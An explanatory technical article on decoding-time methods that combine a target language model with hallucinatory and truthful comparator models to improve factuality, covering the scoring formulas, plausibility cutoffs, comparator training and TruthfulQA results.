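# Hallucinatory and truthful comparator models for improving factuality at decoding time

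## How a language model chooses words, and where a comparator steps in

Large language models write fluent text that is sometimes false. Developers can address this by retraining the model or giving it reference documents. Another approach leaves the model's weights unchanged and intervenes as it writes. Before each word, a program compares the next-word probabilities of this model, called the target model, with those of a second model, called a comparator, and adjusts the target's probabilities. It lowers them for words favoured by a hallucinatory comparator, which is prone to fabrication, and raises them for words favoured by a truthful comparator, which tends to be accurate.

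The Comparator-driven Decoding-Time framework (CDT) uses both hallucinatory and truthful comparators. Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Factuality in Large Language Models via Decoding-Time Hallucinatory and Truthful Comparators*, work at decoding time because they think further training of the target model is laborious and can teach it new spurious patterns.

### From logits to words

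A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of a token = exp(its logit) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "The capital of Pennsylvania is", and only three continuations matter, each a single token. The correct answer is Harrisburg. The model gives the three continuations the invented logits below.

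| Next token | Logit | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 3.0 | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| Harrisburg | 2.5 | 27% | 35% | 36% |
| Pittsburgh | 1.0 | 1% | 8% | 17% |

A decoding method is the rule that picks a token from such a list. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so here it writes "Philadelphia" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and at temperature 1 it writes "Harrisburg" about 35% of the time. Temperature divides every logit before the softmax. A low value concentrates probability on the leading token, and a high value spreads it out. Two common variants discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and top-p (or nucleus) sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities reach a chosen total.

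Whichever rule applies, the model appends the chosen token to the text and starts again. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens* that greedy choices are only locally optimal and can miss a better sequence that begins with a less likely word. An early mistake also becomes part of the text on which every later word depends.

Temperature never changes the order of the candidates, so "Philadelphia" leads in all three columns and greedy decoding won't choose "Harrisburg" at any setting. A comparator can change the order because it adjusts each token's score by a different amount.

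### Hallucination, factuality and faithfulness

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "hallucination" to mean the plausible falsehoods that language models produce. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

An answer can be correct in two senses: factuality is agreement with the world, and faithfulness is agreement with a document or instruction the user has supplied. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with a passage that names the previous holder of an office and a question about who holds it today. An answer that copies the name from the passage is faithful but out of date. A newer name may be correct, but the passage does not support it.

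*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates hallucination from factual error, defining a hallucination as output that conflicts with the model's input or training data. By this definition, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is wrong but not hallucinating if it says, after the 2024 Paris games, that the latest Summer Olympics were in Tokyo. The distinction matters in practice because a model that declines to answer when unsure hallucinates less without knowing any more.

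Work on comparators mostly uses the older, looser sense of "hallucination". *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on conflicts with established facts. Its method, Induce-then-Contrast Decoding (ICD), is the closest forerunner of CDT. Yang and colleagues also cover summaries and document-based dialogue, where faithfulness matters as much as factuality. A comparator that is good at inventing false dates may not be good at misreading a document, so a gain in either factuality or faithfulness is weak evidence of a gain in the other.

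### Why a false word can outrank a true one

Yang and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to the training objective, which rewards a model for matching its training text and leaves some probability on false continuations. This is true, but softmax gives every token some probability, so the objective's leftover probability does little to explain why a false token would be the most probable.

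Sometimes the model never learned the fact. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's rate of false output is roughly at least twice its error rate at sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, we should expect the model, before any further training, to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Reweighting the model's candidates is unlikely to help much with such facts.

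In other cases the model can produce the right answer but still gives a wrong one. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three open models general-knowledge questions six times each and kept the questions that a model got right every time. When they changed the surrounding prompt, the models missed between 4% and 24% of these questions, depending on the model, the question set and the prompt. Even a request for "entirely factual and precise" answers caused errors. With that request, Mistral-7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific, though it had previously placed it correctly in the Indian Ocean. Adding an instruction to stay factual regardless of any issues in the text corrected 9% to 51% of such errors, but at most 3.2% of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly.

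Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked for the right answer inside the network by giving factual questions to eight open models with one to eight billion parameters and decoding each intermediate layer as if it were the last. In 23% to 42% of the failures, the first token of the right answer outscored up to eight decoys of the same kind in the middle layers, but another token had a higher logit at the final layer. Some of these cases will be due to chance. A separate probe trained to find the right token succeeded in 27% to 31% of failures, compared with 10% to 15% for a probe trained on random labels.

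The margin is the right token's logit minus that of its strongest rival, and the right token comes first when the margin is positive. In 67% to 82% of failures, the rival already scored higher in the model's average final state, where more common tokens tended to have higher scores. "Philadelphia" might lead "Harrisburg" partly for that reason. But frequency doesn't fully explain the failures. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction in the network associated with frequency, the right token came first in only 2% to 5% of them. Raising the right token's own score to the level typical of correct answers put it first in 83% to 92%. This can't serve as a remedy because it requires knowing the answer in advance, but it shows that changing the final scores is often enough to correct the first token. Even so, only 31% to 38% of the full answers came out right.

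In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal states to rank them. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it in any of the 1,000 attempts. A method that only adjusts output probabilities has very little to work with in these cases.

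These experiments used small models, but much larger models also fail to recall some facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as stored if a model could complete it in its original Wikipedia context. Of the facts tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning before they answered. The test for recall was strict, and a model passed only if it could answer four questions about the fact, two of them with subject and object reversed. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models could not recall directly, so comparators are not the only way to retrieve them.

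### From toxic language to false statements

The comparator idea began with tone. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from writing toxic text. They trained one copy on inoffensive online comments (the expert) and another on toxic ones (the anti-expert), and combined the three models' logits at every step:

new probabilities = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

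Here z is the original model's logits, z⁺ the expert's, and z⁻ the anti-expert's, while α sets the strength of the adjustment. A token's logit changes only if the expert and anti-expert score it differently, because equal scores cancel.

When plain GPT-2 generated 25 continuations for each harmless prompt, at least one was toxic for 52% of prompts. With the large expert and anti-expert, the figure fell to 13%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 25 to 32, a modest loss of fluency by that measure, though human raters found the two equally fluent. Liu and colleagues also tried the anti-expert alone, with the original model in place of the expert. Toxicity fell to 19%, but perplexity roughly doubled to 52. The same choice arises in methods for improving factuality, where ICD only subtracts a bad model and CDT also adds a good one.

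About 650 toxic comments and some three minutes of training on one graphics processor were enough for a large reduction in toxicity. The method also worked on a version of GPT-3 for which Liu and colleagues could see only the probabilities of the top 100 tokens.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) requires no additional training. It compares a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" from the same family and chooses the tokens whose log-probability under the expert most exceeds that under the amateur. The method was meant to improve prose. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones do, so subtracting the small model's preferences should remove those habits from the large model's text. In one example, the large model gives most of its probability to repeating "Hawaii" or "Honolulu" and only 10% to the correct "1961", which the subtraction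 brings to the top. Human raters preferred the method's text for coherence 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling. Because the amateur also predicts most grammar correctly, subtraction alone can penalize good tokens, so the method adds a plausibility cutoff that excludes any token to which the expert assigns too low a probability.

From 2023 researchers used the subtraction to reduce hallucination. Some contrasted a model's predictions with and without a supplied document, while others contrasted its late layers with its early ones. Zhang and colleagues, who first circulated ICD that year, reasoned that a small model is a poor substitute for one that fabricates, so they trained a copy of the target model to do so. The copy keeps most of the original's abilities, so the two should differ mainly in the fabrication. Yang and colleagues then added the truthful comparator. In their illustration,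 the hallucinatory comparator gives more weight to the wrong answer, "Honolulu", the truthful one favours the correct answer, "Harrisburg", and using both removes the error.

Training a full copy of a large model for each comparator would be expensive. Yang and colleagues avoid it with low-rank adaptation, the technique that *LoRA* (2021) introduced. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes

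y = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices and training changes only these. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries and an adapter of rank 8, that means about 65,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training begins. Afterwards one can add the product BA into W, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

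### Three tests

Research on comparators relies heavily on TruthfulQA, FActScore and HaluEval. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror, and the largest GPT-3 model's answer was that you will have seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call such answers imitative falsehoods, because a model learns them by imitating human text well.

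Comparator studies mostly use the multiple-choice version, in which the model writes nothing and the researcher computes how probable it finds each of a fixed set of true and false answers. Three scores are in use:

- MC1 is the share of questions on which the single best true answer gets the highest score.
- MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true answers, averaged over the questions.
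- MC3 is the share of true answers that outscore every false one, again averaged over the questions.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 35% (the best answer) and 15% to a question's two true answers, and 30% and 20% to its two false ones. The model passes MC1 and scores 50% on both MC2 and MC3.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) tests free writing by having models write short biographies. It splits each biography into atomic facts (short statements with one piece of information each) and checks every fact against Wikipedia. The score is the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies, excluding any the model declined to write. A biography with 30 atomic facts, 18 of them supported, scores 60%. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023.

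*HaluEval* began as a test of whether models can recognise hallucinations. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) took 10,000 examples each from question answering, dialogue and summarisation. For each correct response, they had ChatGPT write two false counterparts and select the more plausible one. For a question about the highway that leads to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, the correct answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. Human readers also labelled 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests and found hallucinations in 19.5% of them. Work on comparators uses the collection mostly as training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used 10,000 of its false question-and-answer pairs to train their comparator to fabricate answers.

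## Combining the target model with its comparators

At every step CDT starts from three lists of next-token probabilities for the same text. For any one token, call the target model's probability t, the truthful comparator's f (for "factual") and the hallucinatory comparator's h. Yang and colleagues combine them by multiplying and dividing:

new probability ∝ t × f^β / h^γ

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side gives each token a score, and dividing each score by their total turns the scores into probabilities. The contrast weights β and γ set how much each comparator affects the result. If both are zero, the result is the target model's own probabilities.

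Programs normally work with the logarithm of this rule, because multiplying very small numbers soon exceeds a computer's precision:

log score = log t + β log f − γ log h

A softmax over these log scores gives the same probabilities as the product. Raw logits can replace the log-probabilities without changing the result, because a token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared across the vocabulary. Using logits therefore shifts every score by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift.

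DExperts, Liu and colleagues' method for reducing toxic text, is the case in which β and γ are equal. CDT lets them differ, so a developer can rely more on whichever comparator is better at a given task.

### What the ratio of the comparators means

When β and γ are both 1, the comparators enter the rule only through the ratio f/h, and Bayes' rule gives this ratio a meaning. Imagine that one of the two comparators writes the next token, and that before seeing the token we give the truthful one a probability π of being the writer. Once we have seen the token, Bayes' rule says:

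P(truthful writer | token) = πf / (πf + (1 − π)h)

P(hallucinatory writer | token) = (1 − π)h / (πf + (1 − π)h)

Dividing the first line by the second removes the shared denominator and leaves the odds:

odds = π/(1 − π) × f/h

If both writers are equally likely to begin with, π is one half, the first fraction is 1, and the odds are f/h. So CDT multiplies the target's probability for a token by the odds that the token comes from truthful text. A different π would multiply every token's odds by the same number, which cancels when the scores are normalized into probabilities.

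Equal weights other than 1 raise the odds to a power. With unequal weights, the result can no longer be interpreted as a power of the odds. For example, with β = 2 and γ = 1, the rule multiplies the odds by an extra f, which favors any token to which the truthful comparator assigns high probability, including words unrelated to truth.

"Truthful text" here means text like the truthful comparator's training examples. If those are longer or more formal than the false ones, the odds will favor length and formality too. Whatever the two comparators have in common cancels out. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare et al., 2020) illustrates this with a model trained on film reviews that can predict text under either a positive or a negative label. The model overrates words such as "cinematic" under both labels, but comparing the labels removes that bias and leaves the difference in tone.

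### A worked example

The table below returns to Yang and colleagues' question about the capital of Pennsylvania, using invented numbers. The vocabulary has four tokens, one of them absurd, and both weights are 1.

| Token | Target (t) | Truthful (f) | Hallucinatory (h) | Odds (f/h) | Score (t × f/h) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 1.4% |
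| Harrisburg | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 2.6 | 20.3% |
| Pittsburgh | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19999 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.3% |
| banana | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 1,000 | 10 | 78.0% |

The rule ranks the two leading cities correctly. The target model gives Philadelphia a higher probability than Harrisburg, by a ratio of five to four. The truthful comparator gives Harrisburg the higher probability, while the hallucinatory comparator gives Philadelphia a much higher one, so Harrisburg's combined score is more than fourteen times Philadelphia's.

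But "banana" scores higher than both, even though the target and the truthful comparator each give it a probability of only 1%. It does so because the hallucinatory comparator gives it a thousandth of that, and dividing by 0.00001 multiplies the score by 100,000. By Bayes' rule, if one of the two comparators generated "banana", the odds are 1,000 to 1 that it was the truthful one. Those odds don't reflect how unlikely both comparators were to generate it.

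The result also depends on an unreliable number, the probability that the hallucinatory comparator gives "banana". If that probability were 0.1% instead of 0.001%, the score for "banana" would be 0.1 and its final probability about 3%. A difference of about a tenth of a percentage point in one comparator therefore decides whether the answer is a city or "banana". Training data provides little basis for choosing between two such small probabilities for an absurd word. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and the program repeats the calculation for every token it writes, so this kind of error has many chances to occur. A larger γ makes the problem worse, since at γ = 2 the score for "banana" would be a million.

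Li and colleagues encountered the same problem with real models when they developed contrastive decoding. In their example about Hawaii, the large model assigned the token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹, and the small model assigned it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. The log of the ratio was 10.6, the highest of any token and far above that of the correct token, "1961".

### The plausibility cutoff

The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed, and that CDT adopts, is to let the target model decide which tokens are eligible before the comparators have any effect. A token stays in only if

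t ≥ δ × (the target's highest probability for any token)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1, the calculation for Pennsylvania runs as follows:

1. The target's highest probability is 0.50, for Philadelphia.
2. A tenth of that is 0.05, so every token needs at least 0.05 from the target.
3. Philadelphia, Harrisburg and Pittsburgh pass. At 0.01, "banana" fails, and the program sets its score to zero.
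4. The remaining scores add up to about 2.82. Dividing by this total gives Harrisburg 92.2%, Philadelphia 6.3% and Pittsburgh 1.4%.

The threshold rises with the target's highest token probability, so fewer tokens pass when the target is nearly certain than when many continuations are reasonable. At δ = 0.1, if one token has more than about 91% of the probability, all the others together have less than a tenth of its share, so it is the only token left and the comparators have no influence.

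The cutoff helps when the next token is easy to predict. Li and colleagues use the example of "unicorn", which their models read as two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. Their method scores a token only by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so "orn" gets a log score close to zero, lower than some bad continuations. The cutoff removes those continuations, so the method selects "orn". But the cutoff also preserves confident mistakes. If the target gives 95% to Philadelphia, no comparator can change the answer unless δ is smaller.

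When Yang and colleagues removed the cutoff from CDT, its scores fell by only 0.4 points on a measure of similarity to reference summaries, 0.4 on a measure of factual consistency for general instructions, and 0.6 on recognising hallucinations in dialogue. The summaries are a weak test because γ was only 0.01 there, so the division in the rule had little effect. Averages over whole responses can also hide an occasional absurd word. They leave the cutoff out when scoring the fixed answers in TruthfulQA, where excluding a single token would reduce the probability of an entire true answer to zero.

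Liu and colleagues instead filter by applying top-k or top-p sampling to the target's probabilities before they bring in the comparators. Top-p with a total of 90% would keep Philadelphia and Harrisburg here and drop Pittsburgh and "banana". The order of the two steps matters, because top-p applied after the combination, with a total of 70%, would keep only "banana".

*GeDi* (Krause et al.) limits the damage by multiplying the target's probability by the probability that a token belongs to the wanted kind of text, whereas CDT multiplies it by the odds. Unlike odds, a probability can't exceed 1. For "banana", odds of 1,000 to 1 become a probability of 99.9%, which leaves its score just under 0.01. In its simplest form, with equal priors and only the next token considered, this rule gives Harrisburg 67% and "banana" 2% without any cutoff.

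It is also the more natural use of Bayes' rule, since it estimates what the target would write if we knew the text to be truthful. But its correction is weaker, giving Harrisburg 67% rather than 92%, and *GeDi* raises the probability to a power above 1 to strengthen it. The priors no longer cancel in this version, and neither does the earlier text, because *GeDi* scores the whole passage so far together with each candidate token.

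### The net exponent

Most words in an answer are not points of fact. After "The capital of Pennsylvania", all three models expect "is", and a scoring rule should leave such words alone. Whether it does depends on the weights. Suppose the target and both comparators give a token the same probability p. The product is then

p × p^β / p^γ = p^(1 + β − γ)

The net exponent is 1 + β − γ. The table shows its effect on two ordinary words to which all three models assign probabilities of 80% and 20%, assuming only these words pass the cutoff.

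| Net exponent | Weights that produce it | More common word | Less common word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | β = 2, γ = 1 | 94% | 6% |
| 1 | β = 1, γ = 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | β = 0.5, γ = 1 | 67% | 33% |
| 0 | β = 1, γ = 2 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | β = 0, γ = 2 | 20% | 80% |

A net exponent of 1 leaves the target's probabilities for ordinary words unchanged. Any other positive value acts on them like a change of temperature. Values above 1 make likely words more likely, and a net exponent of 2 is like a temperature of 0.5. Values between 0 and 1 make unusual words more likely, and a net exponent of 0.5 is like a temperature of 2. Like a change of temperature, this does not affect greedy decoding.

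When the net exponent is zero, the target's ranking of ordinary words has no effect. All those that pass the cutoff are equally likely, so the smallest disagreement between the comparators settles the choice. Below zero, the ranking is reversed, and the least probable word that passes the cutoff becomes the most likely choice. With δ = 0.1 and a net exponent of −1, a word that only just passes is ten times as likely as the target's most probable word. Keeping the text grammatical then depends mostly on the cutoff, and a small δ becomes risky.

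Real comparators never agree exactly with the target, but the same quantity still matters. Rearranging the log form of CDT's rule gives

log score = (1 + β − γ) log t + β log(f/t) − γ log(h/t)

The last two terms measure how much each comparator differs from the target, and they contain any information the comparators provide about truth. The first term applies to every token. If a comparator differed from the target only on facts, the net exponent would control nearly all the other words. Yang and colleagues' published settings give net exponents from −0.9 to 2.99, depending on the task.

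### Rules with a single comparator

A developer who has only a hallucinatory comparator can set β to zero in CDT's rule, which leaves log t − γ log h. *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation* (RCD; Sheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this form with λ in place of γ. *DHI* (Guo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, but written in logits and with β in place of γ.

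Another possibility is to let the target stand in for the missing truthful comparator. Replacing f with t and giving both comparators the same weight α turns the rule into

log score = (1 + α) log t − α log h

Liu and colleagues used this version when they tested their anti-expert alone. *HICD* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a comparator made by disrupting the target's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier words. *CONCOR* (2026) gives it as the general form of current methods against hallucination in models that answer questions about images, with the cutoff as an optional addition.

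In ICD, Zhang and colleagues apply the weight β to the target model. The score is β log t − log h, so a larger β reduces the comparator's relative influence. In the other two methods, a larger β strengthens the comparator, which is truthful in CDT and hallucinatory in DHI. Copying a value of β from one method to another can therefore have the opposite of the intended effect.

All of these are cases of a general form that Huang gives for contrastive methods, a log t − b log h, and they are closer than they look. Whenever a is larger than b, the score equals the (1 + α), −α rule with

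α = b / (a − b), sampled at temperature 1 / (a − b)

RCD with λ = 0.5, for instance, has a = 1 and b = 0.5, which makes it equivalent to the (1 + α), −α rule with α = 1 at a temperature of 2. ICD with β = 2 is the same rule at a temperature of 1. Greedy decoding produces identical text under all three rules if they use the same comparator and cutoff. A rule with a ≤ b can't be rewritten in this form because the temperature would have to be infinite or negative.

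| Method | Log score | Net exponent |
|---|---|---|
| CDT (Yang and colleagues) | log t + β log f − γ log h | 1 + β − γ |
| DExperts (Liu and colleagues) | log t + α log f − α log h | 1 |
| HICD (Jiang and colleagues) | (1 + α) log t − α log h | 1 |
| ICD (Zhang and colleagues) | β log t − log h | β − 1 |
| RCD (Sheng and colleagues) | log t − λ log h | 1 − λ |
| DHI (Guo and colleagues) | log t − β log h | 1 − β |
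| Contrastive decoding (Li and colleagues) | log t − log h | 0 |

Under the (1 + α), −α rule, the net exponent is always 1, so the contrast weight sets only the strength of the comparison, and temperature separately controls how varied the text is. In the other one-comparator rules, changing the weight alters both. O'Brien and Lewis (2023) adopted the (1 + α), −α rule for this reason in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, with a small model as the comparator. They also tried weighting the two models equally, which makes the net exponent zero, and got worse results than when they gave the small model less weight.

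The same idea extends to several hallucinatory comparators. *CRoPS* (2026), which also deals with models that read images, gives each comparator its own α and the target a weight of 1 plus the sum of the αs, so the net exponent remains 1. The comparators need to make different kinds of error, because two identical ones with weights of 0.5 have the same effect as one with a weight of 1 but require running an extra model.

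In the Pennsylvania example, with the cutoff in place, the (1 + α), −α rule with α = 1 gives Harrisburg 80%, compared with 92% when the truthful comparator is included. The size of that gap depends on the invented numbers, but its cause is general. The rule uses the target in place of the truthful comparator, and the target, unlike the truthful comparator, did not rank Harrisburg first.

### The decoding loop

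The whole procedure fits in a few lines of code, where "log_probs" runs a model on the text so far and returns a log-probability for every token in the vocabulary.

```
text = prompt
repeat:
    log_t = log_probs(target, text)
    log_f = log_probs(truthful, text)
    log_h = log_probs(hallucinatory, text)

    score  = log_t + beta * log_f - gamma * log_h
    cutoff = max(log_t) + log(delta)      # minus infinity if delta = 0
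    for every token w:
        if log_t[w] < cutoff:
            score[w] = -infinity

    probs = softmax(score / temperature)
    next  = most probable token, or a random draw from probs
    text  = text + next
until next is the end marker or text is too long
```

All three models receive the same text, including any mistakes already in it. The comparators only rate possible next tokens and don't generate text themselves.

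The models must also divide text into the same tokens, as Krause and colleagues note, so that their probabilities can be matched and combined. CDT meets this condition because Yang and colleagues train both comparators from the base version of the target. The three models can run in parallel, and each can store its internal state between steps to avoid reprocessing the whole text.

Zhang and colleagues describe the cutoff in words as a proportion of the highest probability, but the formulas printed for both ICD and *DHI* use raw logits, so a token passes if its logit is at least a set fraction of the highest logit. This is a different test, and its outcome depends on the overall level of a model's logits.

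Suppose the logits for Philadelphia, Harrisburg and Pittsburgh are 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0, and the threshold is half the highest logit. The threshold is then 1.5, and Philadelphia and Harrisburg pass. Subtracting 4 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the logits become −1.0, −1.5 and −3.0 and the threshold becomes −0.5, so no token passes.

The correct version adds log δ to the highest logit instead of multiplying it by δ. O'Brien and Lewis prove that this is equivalent to the cutoff on probabilities, and Sheng and colleagues write the same test in log-probabilities. With δ = 0.1, a token passes if its logit is within about 2.3 of the highest, whatever the highest logit is.

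## Training a hallucinatory comparator

A hallucinatory comparator has to make the same mistakes as the target model, but with higher probability. One that fabricated at random would rarely assign high probability to the particular falsehood the target is about to write, so subtracting its probabilities would do little good. ICD trains its comparator on false text to try to achieve this, and Yang and colleagues do much the same for CDT.

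### How ICD trains its comparator

The training text has to be false but otherwise well written, or the comparator will learn bad grammar as well as false facts. Zhang and colleagues show ChatGPT a few examples of falsified text and have it alter true passages in the same way. For example, given "ACL 2024 will be held in Bangkok", a sentence about a computational linguistics conference, ChatGPT might replace Bangkok with Singapore or 2024 with 2023.

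For the TruthfulQA experiments, Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 false answers from HaluEval. Li and colleagues, who compiled HaluEval, took questions from the HotpotQA dataset and had ChatGPT answer them incorrectly in one of four ways. ChatGPT could contradict the background text supplied with the question, misunderstand the question, answer at the wrong level of detail, or draw a conclusion that the text doesn't support. For a question about the political party of the man who opened the Royal Spa Centre in 1972, the right answer is Conservative and ChatGPT's false answer is Labour Party. Zhang and colleagues checked HaluEval against TruthfulQA and found no matching questions and no shared run of ten words.

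The training itself is ordinary fine-tuning. If θ stands for the frozen weights and Δθ for the adapter, training looks for the Δθ that minimizes

−Σ log p(false answer | system prompt, question; θ + Δθ)

summed over the examples. In other words, the adapter learns to make the false answers as probable as possible. It changes only the attention layers, and five passes through 10,000 examples in batches of 256 come to about 200 updates. No term in the objective refers to the correct answer. Its probability falls only because probabilities add up to one, and a higher probability for the false answer leaves less for everything else.

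The target is Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained to act as an assistant, but the comparator adds an adapter to Llama-2-7B-Base, the same network before that training. The comparator therefore differs from the target both in having learned from false answers and in lacking the assistant training, which was partly meant to make the model honest. Any gain from the subtraction could come from either difference.

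On TruthfulQA, Zhang and colleagues gave the two models equal weight and used no plausibility cutoff. A token's score is then log t − log h, so the exponents on t and h sum to zero.

### Results on TruthfulQA

The table shows each target's scores under greedy decoding and then with ICD. All the Llama-2 comparators have seven billion parameters except the one marked 1.3B, a smaller Llama-type model.

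| Target | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.62 → 46.32 | 54.60 → 69.08 | 28.12 → 41.25 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 1.3B comparator | 37.62 → 43.01 | 54.60 → 65.57 | 28.12 → 38.20 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 37.75 → 48.47 | 55.67 → 73.47 | 28.16 → 46.04 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 37.70 → 51.04 | 58.99 → 75.01 | 29.79 → 46.54 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 34.93 → 45.75 | 52.14 → 65.51 | 27.19 → 39.67 |
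| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.09 → 58.53 | 55.80 → 74.73 | 28.25 → 50.38 |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the gain on MC1 is about 71 of the 817 questions. Making the target model ten times larger barely improves MC1 by itself, which fits the test's focus on misconceptions that models learn from human text. The 1.3B comparator provides more than half of the MC1 gain with a fraction of the compute.

The gain also grows with the size of the target, although the comparator stays the same size. The difference in size can't fully explain the gain, because MC1 fell to 33.66 when Zhang and colleagues subtracted the ordinary 7B chat model from the 70B one. But the subtraction may still be partly removing the habits of a small model, as in the original contrastive decoding.

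In *Lower Layers Matter*, another team (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the ICD experiment with newer targets, as a baseline for their own method. The comparator was again trained on HaluEval. MC1 rose from 37.00 to 45.09 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, close to the original result, and from 43.13 to 61.76 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For a later version of Mistral-7B-Instruct, it rose from 55.26 to 62.62, a much smaller gain than the earlier version's.

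The same comparators improved accuracy far less on FACTOR, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the true continuation of a passage than to altered, false versions of it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 1.7 points on the three parts of FACTOR, compared with 18.6 points on MC1. The gains on FACTOR would probably have been larger if the comparator had learned to favour false statements in general.

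Multiple-choice gains may also fail to carry over to written answers. In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write answers to TruthfulQA questions and used another model to judge them. Contrastive decoding scored two points below greedy decoding on the first 100 questions. None of Sun's 15 methods used a comparator trained to fabricate, so this doesn't contradict the result of Chen and colleagues, but it is a reason to be careful about assuming that 18.6 points on MC1 would mean more truthful written answers for users.

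### What the training data contributes

The hallucinations ChatGPT writes may not resemble the mistakes a target model makes on its own. To test whether real mistakes work better as training data, Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia, had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer them, and paid human experts to check the answers. This produced 294 real errors. They also varied the amount and format of the synthetic data.

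| Comparator's training data | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparator | 37.62 | 54.60 | 28.12 |
| 294 real errors | 39.22 | 59.27 | 33.11 |
| 1,000 synthetic answers | 39.12 | 57.61 | 30.68 |
| 10,000 synthetic answers | 46.32 | 69.08 | 41.25 |
| Synthetic dialogue replies | 46.20 | 64.81 | 37.20 |
| Synthetic summaries | 45.22 | 63.67 | 36.33 |

The real errors did at least as well as a synthetic set more than three times as large. The difference is about one question on MC1 and larger on MC2 and MC3. This is encouraging for real errors, but they cost far more to collect, and nobody has shown that 10,000 of them would beat 10,000 synthetic ones. Scores kept rising as the synthetic set grew from 1,000 to 10,000, so even the largest set may have been too small.

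Both small datasets, however, made the comparator worse than leaving it alone. The base model, used as the comparator without any training on false text, reaches an MC1 of 41.79, which is higher than with either dataset. A few hundred examples are enough to change how a model writes, but perhaps too few to change which facts it gets wrong.

The results for different formats are harder to interpret. Dialogue replies and news summaries are very different from TruthfulQA's short answers, yet comparators trained on them work nearly as well on MC1 as one trained on question-answer pairs. The comparators may have learned a general tendency to fabricate. Or much of the MC1 gain may come not from falsehood but from something else all three comparators share, such as the lack of assistant training. On MC2 and MC3, the comparator trained on question-answer pairs does better by about four points.

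False answers in HaluEval also differ from true ones in ways unrelated to truth, such as length. *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on detecting hallucinations, reports that the false answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14. About 90% of the correct answers are under 25 characters, compared with only 5% of the false ones. ChatGPT was told to make each false answer only about five words longer than the right one, but five more words can turn a one-word answer such as "Conservative" into a sentence. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that models' natural errors also run longer than their correct answers.

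A comparator trained only on the false answers learns their greater length as readily as their content. Subtracting it would push the target model towards short answers, whether or not they are true. Natural errors are also longer, so this might help on some tests, but a developer could get the same effect by asking for short answers. A simple precaution is to match the false answers to the true ones in length and phrasing before training. We can't tell from the table above whether that would change the scores.

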